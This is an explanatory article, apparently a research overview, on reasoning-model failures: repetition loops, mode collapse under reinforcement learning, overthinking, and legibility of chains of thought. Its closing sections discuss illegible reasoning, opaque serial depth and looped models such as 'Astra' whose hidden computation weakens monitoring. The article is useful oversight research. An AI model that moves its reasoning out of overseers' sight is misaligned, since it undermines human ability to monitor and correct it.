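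After an alarm, the program can insert a sentence telling the model to conclude. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, 88% of looping responses then finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens, compared with 80% when the program waited for visible repetition. These percentages include responses that finished with a wrong answer.

### Training models not to loop

More supervised fine-tuning doesn't necessarily help. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, about a small reasoning model, notes that fine-tuning on reasoning examples left the looping problem in place. In July 2026, the company published a more targeted method in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*. It works in three stages:

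1. Generate responses at a low temperature and find the ones that loop.
2. Locate the first token of the first repetition, often a word such as "So", "Alternatively" or "Wait", and collect up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions.
3. Train the model to prefer those alternatives at that position, while keeping its other probabilities close to what they were.

The method reduced looping from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding. Benchmark scores also rose, because the models now reached answers that loops had prevented. But too much of this training created new loops, and suppressing words such as "Wait" too much made the reasoning worse.

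Once the loops were gone, both models scored best at temperatures near zero. High temperatures may therefore have helped mainly by breaking loops, with little benefit from the extra exploration. *Jais 3* (2026) applies the same method to all six sizes of its Arabic-focused models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, just before reinforcement learning.

Editing a finished model directly can also reduce loops. Lazaridis and colleagues changed or disabled a small number of components in each Gemma 4 model, as few as two neurons in the smallest. On prompts and random seeds they hadn't used to choose the edits, loops fell from 46 to 12 out of 384 responses. When responses could run longer, the two larger models sometimes spent thousands of tokens revising facts they couldn't recall, because the edits can't supply missing knowledge.

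A fix for looping can also look more impressive than it is. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to try to stop it from looping. Before the edit, the small model looped until it reached a 32,768-token limit on 93% of MATH-500 problems. Afterwards, it did so on 33.1%, and its score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. But with thinking switched off, which is the default setting, the original model already scored between 44% and 52%.

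## Why do a model's answers collapse onto a few solutions?

Mode collapse, unlike a loop within one response, shows only when a model answers the same question many times. Each response may be good, but nearly all give the same one or two of the many good answers. For example, there are several ways to make 18 from the numbers 3, 6 and 9, including 3 + 6 + 9 and 9 × 6 / 3. A model with severe mode collapse might answer 3 + 6 + 9 a hundred times out of a hundred.

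The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of generative model that often reproduced only a few of the patterns, or modes, in its training data. Model collapse is a different problem, in which quality declines over several generations of models as each one trains on text generated by earlier ones.

### A favourite random number

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022), a post by a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, described odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, the model that Kojima and colleagues had used. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the original GPT-3 spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. When asked whether bugs are real, the newer model replied almost every time that there is no one answer to the question. Raising the temperature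 to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the responses turned into nonsense.

The original title of the post *Mysteries of mode collapse* mistakenly attributed the collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people are likely to prefer. According to the correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, and the discussion below it, OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model responses that labellers had given the top score. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore narrow a model's answers too, although some of the model responses may have come from models trained with RLHF.

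A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, repeated the test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no such preference for 97. On some prompts, the RLHF model's next-token entropy was higher than the base model's. One reader objected that text-davinci-003 wrote much less varied poetry than its predecessor, and that next-token entropy can miss this lack of variety. For example, a model may vary the wording of each sentence in a story and still end every story with a wedding.

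Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning more systematically in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). They found that RLHF made responses much less varied but helped models handle new kinds of input. The 2022 post described a real effect and attributed it to RLHF, but its main example was a model that had not been trained with RLHF.

### How one right answer overtakes another

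In RLVR, a model learns more often from the answers it gives more often, even though every right answer gets the same reward.

Suppose a question has two right answers. The model gives A with probability 0.30, B with probability 0.20 and a wrong answer with probability 0.50. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is 0.5. Treat the model as having a score zᵢ for each answer, which it converts into a probability:

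pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training that aims to raise the average reward then changes each score, on average, in proportion to

pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward and r̄ the average reward.

| Answer | Probability | Reward minus average | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | +0.5 | +0.15 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.5 | +0.10 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

If the scores change by exactly these amounts, the probabilities become about 0.36 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.41 for a wrong answer. Both right answers become more likely, but the ratio of A's probability to B's rises from 1.5 to 1.58. A's larger probability gives it a larger advantage in the next update as well.

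In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive this feedback for any number of answers and conclude that collapse is unavoidable when training maximises the average reward. But the reward itself doesn't favour collapse, because every mixture of A and B earns the same once the model is always right. In this calculation, A and B would stay equal if they started exactly equal, but any chance imbalance would grow.

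Continuing the example in very small steps, with all wrong answers treated as one, gives these figures:

| Share of attempts that are right | A's share of the right answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 93% |

Much of the narrowing happens late, when accuracy has little room to improve. The table can't predict how fast a real model collapses, because updating a neural network for one answer also affects other answers.

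A rare answer is also hard to bring back, as d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. If B's probability falls to 1%, a group of 16 attempts will include it only about 15% of the time, and at 0.1%, about 1.6% of the time. The expected change in B's score also shrinks towards zero as its probability falls.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, instead attribute much of the collapse to random errors, which arise because real training estimates each update from a limited sample. An ideal update that raises the reward while limiting how far the model's probabilities can move overall would multiply the probability of every right answer by the same factor. For example, the probabilities of right answers A and B might rise from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.36 and 0.24,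 so A would still have 60% of the probability on right answers.

The errors don't cancel out in their effect on entropy. If answers A and B each have half of the probability, a chance sample might shift the split to 60:40 in either direction. Each answer's average share stays at 50%, but entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.97 whichever answer gains. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such noise lowers entropy on average even when every response earns the same reward. The two explanations are compatible, since noise can create a small imbalance that ordinary updates then enlarge.

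### Does higher accuracy use up entropy?

Researchers often track this narrowing through the entropy of the next token, which tends to fall sharply during reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), found that a simple formula linked this entropy, H, to a model's benchmark score, R:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. The model in effect trades entropy for accuracy, and the score reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy reaches zero. Cui and colleagues also found that entropy falls most when training reinforces tokens that were already likely, and that it can rise when training reinforces unlikely ones.

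A model doesn't have to lose entropy to gain accuracy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added a bonus for entropy whenever it dropped below its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than in an ordinary run, where entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off. Ordinary training also made the model overconfident. It assigned higher probabilities to both right and wrong responses, and the gap between the two narrowed.

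Next-token entropy is only a rough guide to how many solutions a model can find, because a model can word the same solution in many ways. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between entropy and pass@64 was 0.59 on one mathematics competition but only 0.13 on AIME 2024. A more direct test requires identifying the distinct solutions.

### ModeBench: counting solutions instead of wordings

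ModeBench, which d'Aliberti and colleagues released in October 2026, consists of problems with several right answers. A program checks whether each answer is right and which solution it represents. There are five kinds of problem:

- colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match
- reaching a target number with given numbers
- writing a one-line Python function that returns factors
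- choosing a sequence of steps that solves an equation
- selecting ingredients that meet dietary limits

In the number puzzle, 3 + 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 + 3 count as the same solution, while 9 × 6 / 3 counts as a different one.

Counting the different solutions found in several attempts would favour accurate models. Suppose a problem has six solutions. A model that is right 10% of the time but spreads its right answers evenly across all six finds 0.75 different solutions on average in eight attempts. A model that is always right, but gives one solution 95% of the time and the other five 1% each, finds 1.39. The second model scores higher despite being far more repetitive.

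ModeBench therefore measures diversity among right answers only:

D = 1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of right answers that use solution c. D is the chance that two right answers, picked at random, use different solutions. With six equal shares, it is 1 − 6 × (1/6)² = 0.83. With one solution at 95% and five at 1%, it is 1 − (0.95² + 5 × 0.01²) = 0.10. The formula 1 / (1 − D) converts these values into an effective number of solutions, which is 6 in the first case and about 1.1 in the second.

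D'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each kind of problem with GRPO and two related algorithms, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL. Diversity was lower after training in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The largest drop was on the Python problems, where the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

They also tested seven much larger models without training them. The table gives results for the hardest problems these models received, excluding the Python ones and ignoring minor formatting errors.

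| Model | Problems solved within eight attempts | Different solutions in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 100.0% | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.6% | 1.75 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 1.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.8% | 1.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.4% | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.8% | 1.35 |

On the colouring problems, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were right, but 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. If the model had spread its answers evenly over the valid colourings, about 19% of pairs would have been identical. Even in 512 attempts at each of the hardest Python problems, it found an average of only 1.34 different solutions out of roughly 355.

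These results don't show that reinforcement learning narrowed the large models' answers, because there were no earlier versions to compare them with. The prompts also had some influence, since GPT-5.4 found about 0.8 more distinct solutions per eight correct answers when d'Aliberti and colleagues removed guidance from the prompts for some equation problems. ModeBench counts only distinct final answers, so two different chains of thought that lead to the same colouring count as one solution.

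### When it matters

The Baker Middle School problem has one right answer, so a model should always answer 1,251. Repetition is also harmless when someone needs just one valid timetable or one working program. Repetition is sometimes better than variety. If a model is 80% sure that a claim is true, it should say "probably" every time rather than "yes" in four responses and "no" in the fifth. A different solution can also be riskier or more expensive than the usual one.

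Collapse is a problem when a system relies on repeated attempts, because extra attempts help only if they differ. This is one reason the base models tested by Yue and colleagues overtook their trained versions when k, the number of attempts per problem, was high. Majority voting also loses much of its value if every chain of thought makes the same mistake.

Creative work often aims for variety. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern's website, links the loss of variety to text that all sounds alike, and cites models that refuse to write unrhymed poems as an example.

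Collapse can also stall further training. Repetitive attempts at a problem tend to all succeed or all fail, and GRPO gets no training signal when they do. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the Python problems with Dr. GRPO, only 1.5% of updates contained a useful signal. Training 50% longer lowered the share of problems solved within eight attempts from 33.8% to 18.2%.

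### More variety without retraining

Raising the temperature can produce more distinct solutions, but it can also lower accuracy. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Sol found 0.67 different solutions in eight attempts at temperature 0 and 1.15 at temperature 2, while the share of right answers fell from 62.1% to 55.9%. For Kimi K3, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 cut accuracy from 96.6% to 21.3%, and most of its responses hit the token limit.

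Using two models works more reliably, because they often settle on different solutions. D'Aliberti and colleagues tried all 21 pairs of the large models, taking four responses from each model. Every pair found 0.12 to 0.27 more solutions per problem than its two models averaged when each gave eight responses on its own.

### Replaying solutions and rewarding rare ones

D'Aliberti and colleagues' own remedy is to save the first right answer of each distinct kind, up to 16 per problem, and keep training on them. Each saved solution gets equal weight, however often the model has produced it. With k saved solutions, this changes the score of solution i in proportion to

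1/k − pᵢ

When A and B are both saved in the earlier example, the change is 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.20 for A and 0.5 − 0.20 = 0.30 for B. If B became very rare, its change would approach 0.5, while the change from ordinary training would approach zero. Replay therefore keeps reinforcing a solution after the model has stopped producing it.

These are average results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, across the five kinds of problem:

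| Training | Solved within eight attempts | Diversity (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 44.4% | 0.004 |
| Dr. GRPO, 50% longer | 43.4% | 0.013 |
| Dr. GRPO with replay | 74.8% | 0.376 |

Replay added about 1% to the total running time. Much of the benefit came from replaying any earlier success. In a separate comparison, saving just one solution per problem produced 58% of the gain in diversity.

The extra solutions helped with some problems when the task changed. D'Aliberti and colleagues removed one option, such as a colour, and checked whether any of four earlier correct answers still worked. Replay made this about 20 percentage points more likely for the colouring problems but made almost no difference for the equation problems.

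Sinha and colleagues change the reward instead. They divide it by how often the answer appears, so that rare right answers earn more. The score of answer i then changes in proportion to

rᵢ − pᵢ Σⱼ rⱼ

That is 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.40 for A and 1 − 0.20 × 2 = 0.60 for B. B catches up, and the probabilities stop changing when each reaches 0.5. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region, while the modified version found all four. In practice, the program uses the current group of attempts to estimate how common an answer is, so it can't reward a solution that doesn't appear in that group.

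### Changing the penalty for drift

GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from a reference model does little to protect rare answers. The penalty uses reverse KL divergence, which averages over the responses of the model in training. Forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses instead, so it heavily penalises the loss of an answer that the reference model often gave. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often:

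| B's share after training | Reverse KL (bits) | Forward KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 3.98 |

The reverse penalty never exceeds 1 bit, even if B disappears completely, while the forward penalty grows without limit.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply forward KL only to problems the starting model already solves reliably, leaving the model free to explore on harder problems. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Bird dataset to write database queries, then tested it on Bird and on Spider, which has different databases.

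| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |

The choice of divergence hardly mattered on Bird. Forward KL preserved more on Spider, though treating easy and hard problems separately may have contributed. Neither penalty kept pass@16 as high as before training.

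Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame reverse KL, arguing that GRPO in effect pushes the model towards the single response with the highest reward. That argument is weaker when rewards are only 1 or 0, because all the right answers tie for the highest reward. Their method, DMPO, gives each attempt in a group a target probability based on its reward and penalises the model for departing from these targets. On a set of hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, it scored 43.9% for solution quality, against 40.1% for GRPO.

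DMPO sets targets for responses rather than distinct solutions, so it can still favour a common solution. If all eight attempts are correct and six give the same solution, that solution receives three-quarters of the target probability.

### Controlling entropy

Developers can also keep entropy up by loosening GRPO's clipping limit, which is normally 1.2 times a token's original probability. This limit mainly restricts rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit to 1.28 times the original probability, entropy no longer collapsed. More varied training problems also helped keep entropy up.

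Entropy control and DMPO do not need a program that can tell one solution from another, so developers can use them on ordinary mathematics problems. Checking against an answer key for these problems usually compares only the final answer, so all valid derivations count as the same solution. Replay can therefore save only one example per problem, and a reward for rare answers cannot favour one valid derivation over another.

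Replay had the best average accuracy and diversity of the methods d'Aliberti and colleagues compared on ModeBench, although another method nearly tripled the effective number of solutions on the ingredient problems. The comparison used only the half-billion-parameter model and did not include DMPO, forward KL, or the method from Sinha and colleagues. Replay also can't restore a solution that the model never produced during training.

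## When does longer reasoning make answers worse or harder to read?

A long chain of thought can go wrong even without repeating itself. The model may keep working after it has found the answer, or drop a good idea too early. The wording may also drift so far from ordinary language that people can't follow it.

### Overthinking and underthinking

The best-known example of overthinking comes from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024). QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, solved the problem 13 times in one response when asked for the sum of 2 and 3. Reasoning models of that time used about 20 times as many tokens on this question as ordinary models. On a wider range of math problems, the first solution in a response already had the right answer in more than 92% of cases.

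Shim and colleagues define overthinking as redundant reasoning that doesn't improve accuracy. Checking 2 + 3 for the twelfth time would be an example. Overthinking is easier to recognize afterwards than at the time, because a model can't be sure that its first solution is right, so checking the answer to a hard problem once may be worth the extra tokens.

Underthinking is the opposite failure, in which a model stops too soon or jumps between ideas without finishing any. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found it in early reasoning models on hard problems. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one promising idea that the model abandoned. Making words such as "alternatively" less likely during generation improved accuracy somewhat without retraining.

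An underthinking response can still be very long. In the same study, wrong responses were on average more than three times as long as right ones and switched between ideas about five times as often.

### Why long responses are often wrong

Figures like these don't show that length causes mistakes, because hard questions lead to both longer responses and more errors. Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions:

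| Questions | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 responses, 90% right | 10 responses, 100% right |
| Hard | 10 responses, 20% right | 90 responses, 30% right |
| All | 83% right | 37% right |

Long responses do better on both kinds of question, yet they look far worse overall because most of them are answers to hard questions.

One remedy is to compare responses to the same question. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) sampled five responses per question, ranked them by length and calculated the accuracy at each rank. Each question therefore counts equally at every rank. But a model may also write more because it has already made a mistake, so the researchers also ran a test that varied how much reasoning they asked for.

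On several tasks, accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. In one, the model had to count someone's fruit. The prompt listed an apple and an orange, but also included an irrelevant probability about the apple's variety. Claude models became more distracted by such details as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's models were less distracted, but when a question resembled a famous puzzle, they tended to apply that puzzle's solution.

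Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, models gave less weight to hours of study, the most useful clue, and more to weaker ones. Showing the models a few solved examples largely corrected this. All the models had trouble with long logic puzzles. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out such failures, so the results show that extra reasoning can hurt, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

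Training a model to write less also tests whether the length was useful. Shim and colleagues compared two models trained this way with the small distilled model that both started from. ThinkPrune's developers trained it under a token limit that they tightened in stages, while LC-R1 learned to keep only the part of a chain needed to reach the answer.

| Model | AIME 2024, pass@3 | Tokens | AIME 2025, pass@3 | Tokens |
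|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0% | 14,195 | 32.0% | 12,616 |
| ThinkPrune | 46.0% | 6,236 | 36.0% | 5,582 |
| LC-R1 | 36.0% | 7,972 | 32.0% | 6,971 |

ThinkPrune cut token use by more than half without losing accuracy on either the 2024 or the 2025 problems. LC-R1 lost ten points on the 2024 problems even though it wrote more than ThinkPrune, so accuracy depends on what a model leaves out as well as how much. The four-point gain on the 2025 problems is within the variation between runs.

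### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) argued that reasoning models break down completely once a problem becomes complex enough. It tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles of adjustable size. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which reasoning models failed, those models also began to write shorter chains, although they had tokens left.

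One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the model had to list them all. The next table assumes ten tokens per move and a 99.9% chance of getting each move right:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
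|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the largest puzzles needed more output than the models could produce, and that models often cut the list of moves short on purpose. When asked instead for a program that prints the moves, they could write one for 15 discs. This shows that they knew the method, but it doesn't test whether they could carry it out.

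The Apple tests had a limit of about 64,000 tokens, which rules out 13 discs or more on these assumptions. The limit doesn't directly explain failures at around ten discs, where the list would still fit. Small errors could partly explain those failures, since the last column falls steeply even though the model is equally good at every move. A sharp drop in the score therefore doesn't prove that the model's ability fell just as sharply.

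Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The puzzles require pairs of people to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The Apple team had counted every response to the impossible puzzles as a failure.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the tests on both puzzles. Given only solvable river crossings, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages. The unsolvable puzzles had badly distorted the river-crossing result, but the models did have difficulty with long, exact procedures.

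A more recent test of open models suggests that a long sequence of steps isn't always a problem. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 models rules of the form "if A then B" and asked whether the last item in the chain was true. They reported responses cut off by a token limit separately from errors. Most models were nearly perfect even with 128 steps.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the right answer was always "True", so a model could score 100% without following the chain. When Islam and colleagues added a rule that contradicted a step, they counted "Indeterminate" as the correct answer. Instruction-tuned models scored close to zero and reasoning models did only somewhat better, although the prompt included no instructions for handling contradictions. The models were also fairly small, with up to 27 billion parameters, so the test is little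 guide to how the strongest models of 2026 would do on the Apple puzzles.

### Why the wording drifts

Chains of thought are readable largely because models first learn to predict natural language. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* explains that a model trained this way tends to use words with their usual meanings. Reinforcement learning then changes the model, and a reward for the final answer does nothing to preserve those meanings.

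DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese, shows the effect. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a second reward for using the right language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the Baker Middle School problem, and two of them are 30% Chinese. GRPO would assign these advantages:

| Attempt | Rewarding the answer only | Adding the language reward |
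|---|---|---|
| Right, all English | +1.00 | +1.25 |
| Right, partly Chinese | +1.00 | +0.67 |
| Wrong, all English | −1.00 | −0.67 |
| Wrong, partly Chinese | −1.00 | −1.25 |

With the answer reward alone, the two correct attempts score the same, so if switching languages helps even slightly, training will make it more common. The extra reward favours English but also weakens the reward for some correct reasoning. DeepSeek reported that in a test with a smaller model, mathematics scores held steady and coding scores fell slightly.

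*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that most of them, though not Claude, wrote some passages that people and other models couldn't follow, then gave a clear answer. This happened more on harder questions. Accuracy fell by 53% when a model had to answer using only the readable parts of its chain, which suggests that the unreadable parts helped. But among repeated attempts at the same question, the less readable ones were no more accurate. The unreadable parts may carry useful information without being a better way to reason.

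OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes in a compressed style. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model before release and could generally understand its raw reasoning, but found more phrases with unclear meanings than in earlier models. The institute expected some of these phrases to make sense with more context. It tested only single exchanges, and early evidence suggested that the reasoning might become harder to read later in long tasks.

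A developer could reward clear writing in the chain, but any such reward, even a simple one like DeepSeek's, is a form of supervision. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that the company tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Without a reward for clarity, however, nothing in the reward keeps the chain readable.

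### Recurrent depth

A model can also reason without writing anything down. With recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, text passes through some of the layers several times, instead of once, before the model produces the next token. If a network has a layers before the loop, b layers inside it and c after it, then r rounds give a total depth of

a + rb + c

Huginn, a research model from 2025, has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it. Running the loop 32 times gives 132 layers of computation, although the network stores only eight. Nobody can read the intermediate results as text.

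*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) offers a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step. Looping a model's layers increases this depth, but so does adding ordinary layers. Raschka points out in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that looped models can still write a chain of thought. They may just need fewer written steps.

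### What is known about Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique called recurrent depth had improved Astra but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The article relied on a person with knowledge of Astra's development. TechCrunch published reactions from safety researchers on 2 September, but its report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), cited The Information for the central claim and did not independently confirm it. TechCrunch also described the technique as working outside sequential thinking, which is misleading because the looping in recurrent depth adds sequential computation that the model doesn't write out.

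Jakub Pachocki responded within hours. His statement, reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*, put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which OpenAI has never published. He left further details of Astra's architecture for later. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which implies that Astra uses some looping. The estimate of three or four rounds in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent* is its author's guess.

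OpenAI disputes that the technique made Astra's thinking less transparent. It told Axios (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026) that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional. In an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki doesn't mention recurrent depth and attributes part of the change to better pretraining, which has made models much more capable without written reasoning.

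Tests support the claim that Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning. The AI Security Institute measured, in minutes, the difficulty of competition problems that models could solve half the time with no chain of thought. Astra reached 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, reached 3.6. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports a separate test in which Astra was also ahead, but by a factor of about four instead of nearly nine.

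Neither test can show how much of the improvement came from looping, because neither compares Astra with a version trained in the same way but without looping. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the improvement is too large for general progress alone to explain, while OpenAI's researchers attribute it to a more capable model and not to the architecture.

Many of the researchers who warned about this were more worried about what might come next. A developer can train a looped model with few rounds and run it with more later, as Huginn's developers did with 64. But more rounds don't always help, and Loopie, a much larger looped model from July 2026, uses only two.

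The hidden rounds may also be partly readable. Some looped models can produce a token after any round, which lets researchers see how the prediction changes. One reader of *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent* tried this with Ouro, a small looped model, and found that the prediction stayed the same in every round for more than 95% of tokens. The changes were often only in phrasing, and the tokens didn't show why they happened.
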